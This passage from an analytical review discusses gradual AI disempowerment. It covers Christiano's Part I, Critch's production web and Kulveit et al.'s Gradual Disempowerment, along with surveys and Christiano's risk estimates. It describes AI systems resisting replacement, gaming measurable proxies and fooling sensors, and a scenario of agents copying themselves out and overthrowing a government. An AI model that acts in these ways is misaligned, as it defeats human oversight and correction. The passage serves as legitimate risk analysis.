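Some people also profit from the way things are and lobby to keep them that way. Clarke notes that Facebook spent $17 million lobbying the US government in 2019, while regulators were trying to bring in new rules.

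Even people with nothing to gain may disagree about whether anything is wrong. Those who think things are fine can point to incomes, crime figures and surveys, because AI systems are improving those numbers. Those who are worried may have only a vague sense that life isn't as good as it could be. Misinformation can make this worse even if nobody believes it, by scattering people's attention so much that they never agree on what to fix.

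People might also depend on AI too much to give it up. Clarke expects that if researchers found that using electricity would eventually make the future worse, some people would modify the grid and others would try to discredit the research, but hardly anyone would give up electricity, because doing so would destabilise society and make conflict more likely. With AI, people would also lose the skills they need to replace it. If AI does most of the work of doctors and lawyers, few people will pay for medical and law schools. *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility* (2026) describes an early form of this in software development. AI-written code still needs experts to check and maintain it, but companies that cut junior jobs stop producing those experts.

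Finally, the AI systems may resist being replaced, because replacing them would temporarily worsen the scores they pursue. Their methods would depend on how broadly they plan. An automated police service that only minimizes today's complaints might offer better protection to people who don't complain, but it won't run a campaign to persuade the public that complaining is useless. A more general system could divide reformers by drawing their attention to different issues, or cut funding for research into AI that pursues harder-to-measure goals.

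Clarke thinks competition, lobbying and honest disagreement would lead people to keep handing over control even after some of them had seen the danger. Dependence and resistance could then make the loss of control permanent. Shah also expected those two to matter most.

### How good are the precedents?

Clarke found three historical cases in which some of these mechanisms operated.

| Mechanism | Climate change | Farming | New Zealand |
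|---|---|---|---|
| Competition | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Lobbying | Yes | | |
| Honest disagreement | Yes | | Yes |
| Dependence and lost skills | | Yes | |
| Active resistance | | | Yes |

New Zealand is the closest match. In Clarke's account, Māori were the only people living there in 1769, and most early contact with the British was peaceful. Māori gained metal tools and guns from trade. Tribes that didn't trade were in danger, because tribes without guns suffered terribly in the Musket Wars. But the British wanted land in return and paid very little for it. In 1848 they bought more than 30% of the country for about NZ$225,000 in today's money. Around 540 chiefs signed the Treaty of Waitangi, knowing that it would bring more settlers.

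Once the British had established themselves, they no longer needed Māori goodwill to get what they wanted. They broke agreements about how they would use the land, confiscated more of it under an 1863 law, and fought wars. By 1872 they had a great deal of control over the country's future. Clarke writes that Māori values have since been only one influence on that future, and not a particularly strong one. Christiano describes human intentions in a similar way at the end of Part I.

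This case shows how a series of reasonable bargains can add up to a loss that nobody would have agreed to at the start, but it is a weaker guide to whether AI would do the same. The British arrived with their own aims and the backing of a distant empire, and Māori had no say in how they thought, whereas people build AI systems and choose when to use them. The case therefore fits Part II of Christiano's essay, where systems seek influence for themselves, better than Part I.

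The other two cases have gaps as well. In the climate case the lock-in is physical, because greenhouse gases stay in the air whatever people decide later. Farming communities outnumbered and displaced hunter-gatherers, and after some generations the farmers couldn't go back to foraging because they had too many people to feed and had lost the old skills. But Clarke admits that researchers disagree about whether farming made people's diets worse. He also picked cases in which the mechanisms worked, and leaves the search for cases in which they failed to later work. The ban on chemicals that damage the ozone layer would be an obvious case to examine, since governments agreed to it even though companies were making money from those chemicals.

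Clarke uses police statistics to ask how much harm a bad measure can do. American police departments track crime and police activity with a system called CompStat, and its figures affect officers' pay and promotion. According to Clarke, whose source is a podcast, CompStat made cities much safer at first. Later, officers failed to record crimes or misreported them. To raise their activity figures, they also targeted people of the same age and race as known offenders. At one point reported crime in New York was down 80%, while officers said in interviews that the real fall was about 40%.

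If both figures start from the same 100 crimes, 60 were still happening but only 20 were recorded, so two in three were missing from the record. People were still much safer than before. Clarke finds it plausible that cities would have been even safer without the pressure to hit these targets, because other successful reforms began at the same time. To show this, someone would have to compare these cities with similar ones that didn't use the system.

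The tampering became known because officers knew about it and some of them talked. Clarke worried that AI systems would be harder to catch. Shah disagreed, since researchers can inspect a neural network much more closely than a human brain. He argued that if AI systems replace police officers one by one, the department should stay about as easy to understand as it was. Another commenter replied that people can ask a newspaper editor why a story is on the front page but can't ask Facebook's algorithm why it showed someone a post.

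Clarke came to agree that AI would replace individual people before it replaced whole institutions. But he thought competition might then favour organisations with structures no human would recognise, where an AI chief executive could fill the junior posts with copies of itself.

### Critch's production web

Resistance by AI systems is the part of Clarke's account that depends most on the systems' goals. Two other accounts are meant to work without assuming this resistance.

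In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), the AI researcher Andrew Critch imagines software that recommends better business decisions. Managers find it can do nearly all of their job, and companies that automate less fall behind. The most automated companies trade mostly with one another because doing so is faster, and eventually they can together make almost anything without outside help. Customers get very cheap goods, and workers who lose their jobs get generous payoffs.

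The companies find banks too slow and switch to digital currencies, which leaves regulators without a paper trail. The courts can't help, because the test in competition law is whether consumers are worse off, and consumers are doing very well. By the time everyone agrees that the companies aren't serving people, too much depends on them. The companies gradually use up farmland, drinking water and oxygen, which machines don't need.

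Critch tells the story several times with the steps changed. In one version engineers lose their jobs before managers do, and in another the banks automate themselves. The story ends the same way each time because the pressure to produce more stays the same. He compares this to a group of friends walking to a restaurant. If one of them wanders off, the others keep going and she catches up. It also makes little difference who walks in front. Persuading the whole group to eat elsewhere may be easier than persuading one person to leave the group. Similarly, Critch thinks fixing or shutting down one AI system might achieve little, and that people should also work on reducing the competitive pressure.

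Christiano replied that the machines in this story are misaligned in the ordinary way. A company that served its shareholders would also automate everything and trade as fast as its rivals, but it would then give the shareholders the proceeds. If food and oxygen were running out, it would work as hard to secure them as to build factories. He asked why an AI chief executive that was on the board's side wouldn't explain to the board what was happening.

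Critch answered that the board would have given up those meetings. At first the AI regularly checks its decisions with the board. The checks slow the company down, so the board asks for fewer of them, even though the AI warns that its decisions will drift from what the board wants. Every board wishes the others would stop, but the boards never reach a deal. Critch treats alignment as a matter of degree, and small losses compound. A system that preserves 99.99% of what people want at each step will preserve practically none of it after a million steps.

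To Christiano, a system that keeps people happy with each decision while drifting away from what they want is a standard example of misalignment. The disagreement is partly about what "misalignment" means, but another commenter pointed out that it also depends on how much work the checks take. If a small team could fix the AI in a couple of days, its faults are minor, and most of the blame belongs to a race in which nobody can spare that time. If a check takes a large part of the effort that went into training the AI, the AI was badly misaligned from the start.

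They also disagreed about how strongly competition favours machines that want nothing except more resources. Christiano thought the advantage was tiny. Suppose wealth grows in proportion to the fraction of income that people save. When the economy grows by a factor of G, the share held by a group that saves a fraction s is multiplied by

G^(s/a − 1)

where a is the average fraction saved. His example had an average of 99% and an economy that grows 10,000-fold.

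| Fraction saved | Group's wealth afterwards (1 at the start) | Group's share of all wealth (1 at the start) |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 10,000 | 1 |
| 95% | 6,900 | 0.69 |
| 50% | 105 | 0.01 |

Christiano estimated that a group saving 95% would lose about half its share, while the formula gives a loss of about a third. Either way, people who spend a few percent of their income on living well keep most of their influence for a very long time. People who spend half of their income become a hundred times richer but lose 99% of their share.

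Critch thought the danger would come earlier. A slightly faster and more ruthless business culture could take over one country, which would then threaten its rivals until they allowed the same thing. Carl Shulman objected that a handful of governments and the companies under their authority could force a slowdown, and are few enough to strike a bargain. He argued that honest AI advisers would tell these governments' leaders that they were about to die along with everyone else, and that the major powers have so far avoided a nuclear war.

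Shulman's objection is strong if the advisers are honest. But he agreed with Critch that competition matters, because it is the main reason people would give badly aligned AI enough freedom to cause a catastrophe. Critch's story is more convincing as an explanation of why people would deploy such AI than as a description of a catastrophe in which the AI has no serious faults.

### When institutions stop needing people

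In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue that institutions serve people partly because people can vote, strike and choose what to buy, but more because the economy, culture and the state can't run without them.

In the United States, about 60% of national income goes to labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy, so most companies have to offer something that people want. Governments need taxpayers, and they need soldiers and officials, who can refuse orders. Harmful ideologies have also been limited, because those that ruined their followers tended to disappear with them. If AI can do the work, fight the wars and spread the ideas, these protections all weaken at once. This can happen even if the AI systems don't seek power, because companies, governments and consumers would each have ordinary reasons to prefer them to people.

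Kulveit and colleagues compare the result to a rentier state, which is funded by income such as oil revenue and so depends less on its citizens. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) makes the same comparison and argues that governments should start taxing AI before they lose their reasons to care about citizens. It also claims that most people in Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty, which is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman. Those two countries show that a government can keep people comfortable while giving them very little say in how they are governed.

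When people rely on a healthy institution to protect them from the others, that institution can gain power over them. Kulveit and colleagues call this shifting the burden. For example, if wages disappear, the state could tax AI companies and pay everyone an income, but people would then rely on a government that no longer needed them. If the state also protected them from harmful AI-made culture, it would gain power over what they think.

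They distinguish two degrees of disempowerment. In *relative* disempowerment, people may be richer than ever but control a shrinking share of what happens, like the group in the table that saves half its income. They compare this to Indigenous cultures in North America, which now produce elaborate art and reach wide audiences but have little influence over the countries around them. In *absolute* disempowerment, AI outbids people for land and energy until they struggle to meet basic needs, even though the economy is very rich.

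In Christiano's scenario, AI systems work to make things look good, so better alignment would prevent the catastrophe. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit and colleagues say that aligning individual systems isn't enough, because people could lose control even if each one does what it is asked.

### Would everyone really lose?

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes on the paper, accepts that wages would disappear but argues that the income would go to the owners of capital, who are human, because AI systems don't own anything by default. The owners could have AI invest it for them. If AI systems did earn wages, competition from cheap copies might push those wages down to subsistence, and governments could tax them heavily. On this view, a small number of people would probably become extremely powerful, which would be bad for everybody else but would not disempower humanity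 as a whole. The notes also question how the few dozen people who run the leading governments and AI companies could lose their power if truthful AI was telling them what was about to happen.

Jan Kulveit replied in the comments that property is safe only while a state enforces property rights, so this answer makes people even more dependent on the state. He also doubted that people with formal power would keep real power. For example, Britain's tax authority, His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, descends from officials who began collecting customs for the king around the 13th century. The king once decided what to collect and could spend the money, but now he can do neither. Kulveit expects government AI to likewise serve the institution, whoever is nominally in charge.

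Another commenter pointed out that kings didn't lose their power quietly. Charles I and Louis XVI tried to overrule their parliaments and were executed, and later British kings, knowing this, gave way peacefully. Kulveit's example still shows that titles can outlive the power they stand for, but the history behind it looks more like a violent takeover in some countries, followed by surrender in others, than a gradual drift.

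The notes then try to describe the most convincing version of the threat. People use AI that is somewhat misaligned but doesn't seek power, because it gives them an advantage over their neighbours. They come to prefer AI that plays down the problem, and they adopt ideologies in which nothing is being lost. This scenario is very close to Part I of Christiano's essay. The notes call it coherent but unlikely, partly because such a gradual problem leaves time to respond, and partly because millions of AI researchers could work on alignment in the meantime.

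Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises gradual scenarios for including only feedback that makes matters worse and for treating people as onlookers. Disruptive technology has repeatedly provoked organised resistance. English textile workers broke machines in 1811–12, farm workers did the same in the 1830s, and American screenwriters went on strike in 2023 and demanded rules on the use of AI. Jedlička can imagine a conflict between "AI-loyalists", whose jobs depend on the technology, and a movement of people who have lost theirs. He also expects the United States, China and the European Union to diverge, which makes a single worldwide outcome less likely.

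The criticism is fair to *Gradual Disempowerment*, which says little about revolt except that AI-powered security forces could predict and stop it. It applies less to Christiano, who expects people to push for reform and fail. Jedlička's examples are also better evidence that people resist than that they succeed. He grants that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived. The screenwriters had leverage because studios needed scripts from them, and workers lose that kind of leverage when AI can do their work. Jedlička also concedes that suppressed unrest could strengthen the existing order, and that people could still lose control permanently.

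People without jobs can still vote. *How to Count AIs* (2026) defends a new legal form through which AI agents could accumulate resources, and responds to worries about disempowerment by arguing that people will still be able to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. These powers protect people as long as voters can tell what is happening and officials carry out voters' decisions, but both conditions fail in Christiano's scenario. *Gradual Disempowerment* likewise describes elections that continue while AI drafts, interprets and implements the laws.

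### What would be lost?

Clarke found that people who discussed Part I had very different endings in mind. He described four.

| What happens to people | Compared with today |
|---|---|
| They become powerless and slowly die out, as some insects are doing now | Much worse |
| They are free of disease and ageing but have no real freedom or understanding, and spend their lives in addictive, unrewarding virtual worlds | Worse |
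| Their values are one influence among many, and they get to use 1% of the resources within humanity's reach | Better |
| They lead fairly worthwhile lives, because they corrected the proxies along the way, but still can't use all of those resources | Much better |

Clarke thinks Christiano had the third of these worlds in mind, but sees no clear reason to consider it the most likely. One commenter doubted that such a world could last. In the commenter's example, an AI system that reduces crime might begin with better schools and less lead pollution, but nothing marks the point where it should stop, and a powerful enough system could rewire people's brains to make them obey the law. The commenter accepted that decades of milder trouble could come first.

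Life in the third of these worlds is better than it is now, so whether it counts as a catastrophe depends largely on how value grows with resources. Someone who thinks that twice the resources, used well, would do twice as much good will conclude that humanity has lost 99% of what it could have achieved. But a person who cares mostly that a few billion people live safely and happily may see hardly any loss. Kulveit and colleagues take the first view, calling relative disempowerment an enormous loss of human potential even if nobody's quality of life falls below today's level.

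Some people would welcome a world run by AI. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* describes humans as selfish, closed-minded and incompetent, and argues that refusing to hand over decisions to well-aligned AI could be a grave mistake. It compares leaving humans in charge in such a world to letting a ten-year-old make big decisions. In a comment on Kulveit's forum post about the paper, Matthew Barnett asked whether a gradual and peaceful loss of human power might be good from an impartial point of view. He noted that the aristocracy lost influence in the industrial revolution and that people don't generally regret it.

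The argument from competence assumes that AI shares people's goals, but in Christiano's scenario, by definition, it doesn't. The ten-year-old is better off with wise guardians, but not with guardians whose only goal is to have her say she is happy. Barnett's comparison depends on who gains the power. When the aristocracy declined, other people gained power, and their lives mattered just as much. It is an open question whether AI systems have lives that matter. If they do, an impartial observer has to count their gains, but otherwise nobody has gained what people lost.

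Even if people's lives really do improve, there are reasons to think that false beliefs harm them. The philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a machine that could give someone any experiences they liked while they floated in a tank. He thought most people would refuse to plug in for life because they want to do things, not just feel as if they had. Their reluctance may partly reflect attachment to the life they already have, but the earlier example of the investor who paid to restore a wetland doesn't depend on that reluctance. If her advisers only convince her that the wetland exists, she is as satisfied as she would have been with a real one, but she hasn't got what she wanted. On any view that measures welfare by whether people get what they want, she is worse off without knowing it.

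Self-government may matter even when people live well. Kulveit and colleagues compare disempowered people to cattle on an industrial farm, fed and housed by systems they neither understand nor influence. Political philosophers have long used the example of a slave with a kind master. The slave may eat well and never be whipped, but only because his master allows it, and many people think this is wrong in itself. Someone who cares only about welfare also has a reason to object, because the slave can do nothing if the master changes his mind. People who can't remove the systems that run their society are in the same position, however good the current measures of their welfare are.

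People have only limited self-government now. One vote almost never decides an election, and even a large majority of citizens can't simply order a company to switch off a data centre. But people can collectively notice mistakes and eventually correct them. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) bases its definition of permanent disempowerment on this ability. Under that definition, humanity is permanently disempowered once it has lost meaningful influence over civilisation's long-term direction and has no realistic way to get it back, even if people survive and prosper.

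On that definition, a society could let AI run its hospitals, courts and farms without being disempowered, provided that people could replace the AI and had institutions able to revise the arrangement. People could therefore enjoy most of the benefits of a world run by AI without making the handover permanent, which answers part of the case for such a world. But Clarke's five mechanisms could remove people's ability to reverse the handover while the benefits continued, and people who were content with the results would have little reason to check whether they could still reverse it.

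## How likely researchers find the scenario

In August 2020, Sam Clarke, Alexis Carlier and Jonas Schuett asked 135 researchers which kinds of AI catastrophe they found most likely. Two of the options were the scenarios in parts one and two of Christiano's 2019 essay. The researchers worked independently or at leading organisations in AI safety and governance. Seventy-five of them (56%) replied. A summary of the results, *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, came out in June 2021.

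Survey respondents had to assume that AI had caused an existential catastrophe, meaning one that destroys humanity's long-term potential even if some people survive. They then gave a probability for each way the catastrophe could have happened.

| Scenario | What happens | Mean answer |
|---|---|---|
| "Superintelligence" | A single hostile AI quickly becomes able to dominate the world | 16% |
| Part II of the essay | Several AI systems, accidentally trained to seek influence, fail catastrophically, and humans die out or permanently lose all influence over the future | 16% |
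| Part I of the essay | AI systems pursue easily measured goals, and humans permanently lose some influence over the future | 18% |
| War | AI makes a war between humans much worse | 15–18% |
| Misuse | Someone deliberately uses AI to cause the catastrophe | 15–18% |
| Something else | | 25% |

The averages add up to a little over 100%, probably because the survey asked people to skip any scenario they had thought about for less than an hour, so each average comes from a slightly different group.

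The wording makes Part I hard to compare with the other scenarios. Part I required people to lose only *some* influence, so more outcomes could count, but respondents had to exclude any case in which Part II or the single hostile AI also occurred. Christiano thinks a comfortable decline could end in an open takeover within about a year, and a respondent who agreed would have counted that whole sequence under Part II. The 18% is therefore an estimate for a slow loss of control that never turns into a sudden one.

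Respondents also disagreed more than the averages show. The median answer for each of the five named scenarios was between 10% and 12.5%, but at least one respondent gave each scenario 70% or more. Nearly two-thirds of respondents gave at least three scenarios 10% or less. Their confidence in their answers was also low, with a median of 2 on a scale from 0 (choosing at random) to 6 (as certain as the odds of a fair die).

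Clarke and his colleagues warned readers not to rely too much on the results. The scenarios overlapped, and some people who chose "something else" described variations on the named ones. The definition of an AI catastrophe was also very broad, covering anything people could have avoided by developing, deploying or governing AI differently. Read literally, it includes a nuclear war in a world without advanced AI, if a well-aligned AI would have prevented it. The survey's designers meant to include such cases but hadn't said so, and one respondent remembered being unsure about them.

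### Why 18% is not a forecast

The survey's percentages are conditional probabilities. They show how people divide up the bad outcomes, not how likely they think a bad outcome is.

Suppose AI causes an existential catastrophe in 100 of 1,000 possible futures, and 18 of those catastrophes follow Part I. The probability of Part I is then 18% given a catastrophe, but only 1.8% overall. If better safety work prevented 70 of the other 82 catastrophes, Part I would account for 18 of the remaining 30, or 60%, although its overall probability would still be 1.8%.

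The survey also asked how likely an AI catastrophe was. *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks* reports a median answer of about 10%, rising to about 25% if nobody made a directed effort to prevent it. Individual answers ranged from 0.1% to 100%, so one respondent could give Part I a smaller share of the risk than another did and still consider it more likely overall. For example, a 5% share of a 50% risk is 2.5%, about 36 times as high as a 70% share of a 0.1% risk, which is 0.07%.

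The respondents had also chosen to work on the dangers of AI, and they answered more than two years before ChatGPT was released. The survey is a useful record of this community's views in 2020 but a poor guide to its views now.

### What later surveys measured

Later surveys asked more people but combined the relevant outcomes in one question. In 2023, a survey of AI researchers asked for the probability that AI would cause human extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2% among the 1,321 people who answered. The mean is much higher because a minority gave very large numbers. The question doesn't separate a slow loss of control from a sudden one, and someone who expected people to live comfortably with little influence might not have counted that as severe disempowerment.

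In the same work, audience members at a Harvard talk on AI risk gave a mean answer of 50.5% to a similar question before the talk. They had chosen to attend, and the question included the added condition that AI development would continue unimpeded, so the difference is weak evidence of how opinion has changed since 2023.

Joe Carlsmith made a more explicit estimate in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). He broke the argument into six premises, gave each a probability, and arrived at about a 5% chance of an existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070. By May 2022 he had raised this to more than 10%. He meant the estimate to cover slow and fast progress, one system or many, and both outer and inner alignment failures, so we can't use it to tell which route is more likely.

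Forecasters have become more worried too. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports that a panel of experts and superforecasters (people with unusually good forecasting records), surveyed in May and June 2026, thought a major harmful event driven by AI was more likely than not by 2050. A few weeks earlier, in the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the panel had raised its expectations of AI's overall impact compared with nine months before. But the question about harm counted deaths, and nobody has to die in Part I, at least while it still looks like prosperity, so even a forecaster who was certain that Part I was coming could answer no.

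Researchers also disagree about loss of control in general. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) notes that some experts consider it implausible, some consider it likely, and others see a modest risk that deserves attention because the outcome would be so severe. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a survey of AI researchers in which more than half favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development. This shows how worried they are but doesn't identify which failure they have in mind.

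### What each scenario has to assume

Another way to judge plausibility is to look at what must be true for each takeover scenario to happen, as two comparisons published in September 2021 do. The first sorts seven scenarios by the speed of AI progress, the number of systems that take over, and how those systems' goals go wrong.

| Scenario | Speed | Systems | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain in a box | Sudden jump | One | Either an outer or an inner failure |
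| Flash economy | Jump over several months | Several | Outer: each system maximises production in its own industry |
| Part I | Gradual | Many | Outer: the measures are fairly close to what people want |
| Christiano's 2021 story | Gradual | Many | Outer: AI makes the world look good through sensors it can fool |
| Production web | Gradual | Many | Outer: AI maximises production and ignores approval |
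| Part II | Gradual | Many | Inner: AI learns unrelated goals |
| One system pulls ahead | Gradual at first | One | Either |

On this view, the gradual stories with outer failures differ mostly in how much the measures leave out. In Part I, people measure so many aspects of life that AI would find it hard to kill everyone without making the figures worse. The comparison gives perhaps a 50% chance that the AI systems would leave some people alone, though without much power. In the 2021 story, the sensors are easier to fool, so AI can seize them earlier and has less reason to keep anyone alive.

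The second comparison concerns why people would let a slow disaster continue. The usual explanation is competition, but history has examples for and against it. Countries have fought wars without using nuclear weapons that might have helped them, which suggests that people can hold back from something obviously dangerous. But countries kept burning fossil fuels long after evidence of climate change appeared, because the benefits came quickly and everyone shared the damage. Part I looks more like the fossil fuel case, since it produces few visible disasters and makes people richer in the meantime.

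Slow stories also depend on how well people can correct AI through small fixes. If the fixes always work, there is no catastrophe, and if they never work, repeated failures would probably frighten people into slowing down. The worst case is in between, where fixes work on weaker systems, people become confident and give AI more authority, and the fixes then fail on stronger systems. Part I and the 2021 story both depend on this middle case.

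In Part II, fixes don't correct the AI's underlying goal. According to the comparison, worse accidents are therefore likely along the way, and competition would have to be stronger to explain why people keep using AI after them. In Christiano's essay, however, there may be no serious warning.

Part I has some advantages by this method. It doesn't require an AI capable of seizing power, because people hand power over, and it doesn't depend on many specific mistakes. Companies have to automate widely, and governments have to respond poorly to fairly mild warnings. But the AI systems must also be in use for years, during which people neither solve the problem nor run into a more sudden one.

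### Christiano's changing estimates

Christiano's numbers are hard to compare because they answer different questions.

| Date | What he estimated | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | The median outcome | People avoid catastrophe |
| 2021 | Average share of humanity's potential lost because people fail to align AI | 10–20% |
| 2023 | An AI takeover | 22% |
| 2023 | People irreversibly damage their future within ten years of building powerful AI | 46% |
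| November 2026 | A takeover within three years, if development goes as fast as possible | About 50% |
| November 2026 | A takeover within one year | Nearer 10% than 1% |
| November 2026 | Superintelligence within one year, if developers don't slow down | About one in three |

Christiano's 2019 comment under the essay implies only that he thought success was more likely than not, which is consistent with either a 5% or a 45% chance of catastrophe. In an early interview, AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano*, he guessed that failure to align AI made the future 10% worse on average, and admitted that he had made the number up.

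In 2021, Christiano gave Filan a range of 10% to 20% for the average loss of humanity's potential. By this measure, a 20% chance of losing everything and a 40% chance of losing half would both count as 20%. He thought that a complete failure of alignment would destroy close to 100% of that potential, though perhaps slightly less than leaving the Earth barren would.

In 2023 Christiano tried to clear up the confusion by answering several versions of the question. His 22% for a takeover combined 15% for the AI that people build themselves and 7% for smarter AI that it builds later. *Graphical Representations of Paul Christiano's Doom Model* shows how he reached a total of 46%. To the 22% he added a 9% chance that most people die for other reasons, for example in a more destructive war, and a 15% chance that people ruin their future in some other way, such as by driving themselves crazy or creating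 a permanent dystopia.

None of these categories matches Part I exactly. A world run by AI systems that pursue bad proxies could count as a takeover, while a world in which manipulation has wrecked people's judgement could belong in the last group. Christiano told readers to treat his numbers as having half a significant figure, and said he might answer 33% one day and 66% the next.

In September 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) quoted Christiano as seeing a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control very soon. That November, in the lectures Wells quotes, he called a takeover within three years "something like a coin flip" if AI development continued as rapidly as possible. He hoped governments would slow it down, but thought the risk would remain exceptionally high even if they did. A week later he gave Patel the two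 one-year estimates, speaking as a private citizen and not for the board he had joined.

The 10% one-year risk of takeover allows for the possibility that developers slow down, while the one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year assumes that they don't. Dividing the first figure by the second therefore doesn't give a reliable estimate of the chance of takeover if superintelligence arrives, though it suggests 30%. Christiano put the one-year risk at "significantly more than" 10% if developers don't slow down.

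The 2023 figure most comparable to Christiano's 2026 coin flip is one he gave in the comments, not the 22%. He wrote that the chance of takeover by AI that people built would be about 50% if nobody made any effort to avoid it, compared with 15% on realistic assumptions. Going as fast as possible, as the 2026 estimate assumes, isn't quite the same as making no effort, but the two figures are similar, so the change from 22% doesn't show that the risk doubled. The biggest change is that the 2026 estimate requires takeover within three years, while the 2023 one allowed for it whenever people built sufficiently powerful AI.

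He may have become more pessimistic about control as well. If he gave a hypothetical 70% chance of sufficiently powerful AI within three years at full speed, a 50% chance of takeover would imply about a 71% chance of takeover once such AI exists. Any figure below 100% would put that chance above half. He also told Patel that no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control a superintelligence.

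Christiano's reasons for the change were mostly about the speed of AI progress. In *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, Constantin (2026) reports that he pointed to hundreds of mathematical results that OpenAI and Anthropic systems produced in about a month, and to findings by METR. His main short-term worry is that AI will increasingly automate AI research. In *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, Mowshowitz (2026) says that, except for the timing, Christiano's account is close to one he might have given a decade earlier.

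### Does fast progress rule out the slow version?

In 2021, Christiano gave AI a 5% to 10% chance of doing most human work much faster within ten years, and a 50% chance within forty. He expected one to five years between AI that doubled people's productivity and AI that made human labour obsolete. He told Filan that his default picture of failure was a world that "will gradually drift off the rails" while people made little effort to stop it.

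His 2026 scenario, as summarised in *Timelines are getting crazy short* (Häggström 2026), begins differently. A swarm of AI agents gains control of the company that built it and copies itself out. Billions of copies then take over internet infrastructure and overthrow the US government. This is much closer to the stereotype of AI catastrophe. Christiano had said in *What failure looks like* that failure would look more like the stereotype if progress were fast enough.

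Suppose the slow loss of control in Part I requires five years of wide AI use and follows such a period 10% of the time. If the chance of getting those five years falls from 80% to 30%, the chance of a slow loss of control falls from 8% to 3%. A faster takeover may become more likely at the same time, so the total risk could still rise.

The slow version's mechanism can still operate inside a company. Christiano told Patel that better grading of AI's work and fixes for reward hacking should help for the next few generations of models. He hopes AI systems will work out how to control superintelligence during rapid progress. This resembles the dangerous middle case described above, in which fixes work until the systems become too capable. Developers may have to judge safety research they can't fully follow. The process would take months and involve a few thousand people, so voters and consumers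 might never live through the long, prosperous decline.

A successful slowdown could make the slow version more likely again. Christiano wants AI companies to stop improving their training algorithms until they have much better security, which he thinks would take at least months, and possibly six to twelve of them. A longer slowdown would give companies, police forces and ministries time to adopt AI widely before it could take over. It would also give researchers time to solve alignment, so it could still reduce the total risk even if Part I made up more of the remaining risk.

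Some researchers still focus on the gradual route. Kulveit and colleagues cite the 2019 essay as arguing that sudden disempowerment is unlikely. That no longer fairly describes Christiano's view, and the essay itself included sudden breakdowns, but their argument doesn't depend on his. In October 2026, CBS News reported in *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of* that researchers said the time to prepare for gradual disempowerment was now.

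### Reasons to expect slower change or successful correction

Christiano was once among the more optimistic researchers in this debate. AI Impacts interviewed him, Rohin Shah and two others about why AI might turn out well. By early 2020, Shah had reported that all four thought sudden jumps in AI progress were fairly unlikely. They also expected the wider field to try to fix problems as evidence of them appeared, and thought the problems would be easier to solve once people knew more about powerful AI.

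Those expectations have proved partly right. AI research has sped up enough to alarm one of the four. But evidence of problems has appeared, and the survey Sandle reports suggests many researchers have noticed. Even researchers who want to slow down may not do so, though. According to Constantin, Christiano thinks a pause on algorithms would be reasonably likely if everyone at OpenAI and Anthropic agreed on it, but he admits that few people share his view.

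A commenter on the 2019 essay expected people to solve Part I almost by default, because capable AI could also improve human reasoning. The debate experiments described earlier give this limited support.

Others doubt that change will come so fast. Kapoor and colleagues found that AI agents are weak at open-ended research, which could slow the automation of AI research if the weakness lasts. Jedlička argues that the gradual accounts of disempowerment also assume uninterrupted technological progress. If unrest or conflict between countries interrupts it, people may have more time than either the gradual or the sudden accounts allow.

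If Robin Hanson's doubts about agency losses are correct, Part I is less likely, however fast AI progresses. One researcher who replied to Christiano's 2023 estimates thought the world was robust enough that derailing it without a takeover would require an active effort. This researcher had similar estimates to Christiano's, but took the agreement mostly as a sign that such numbers convey little information.
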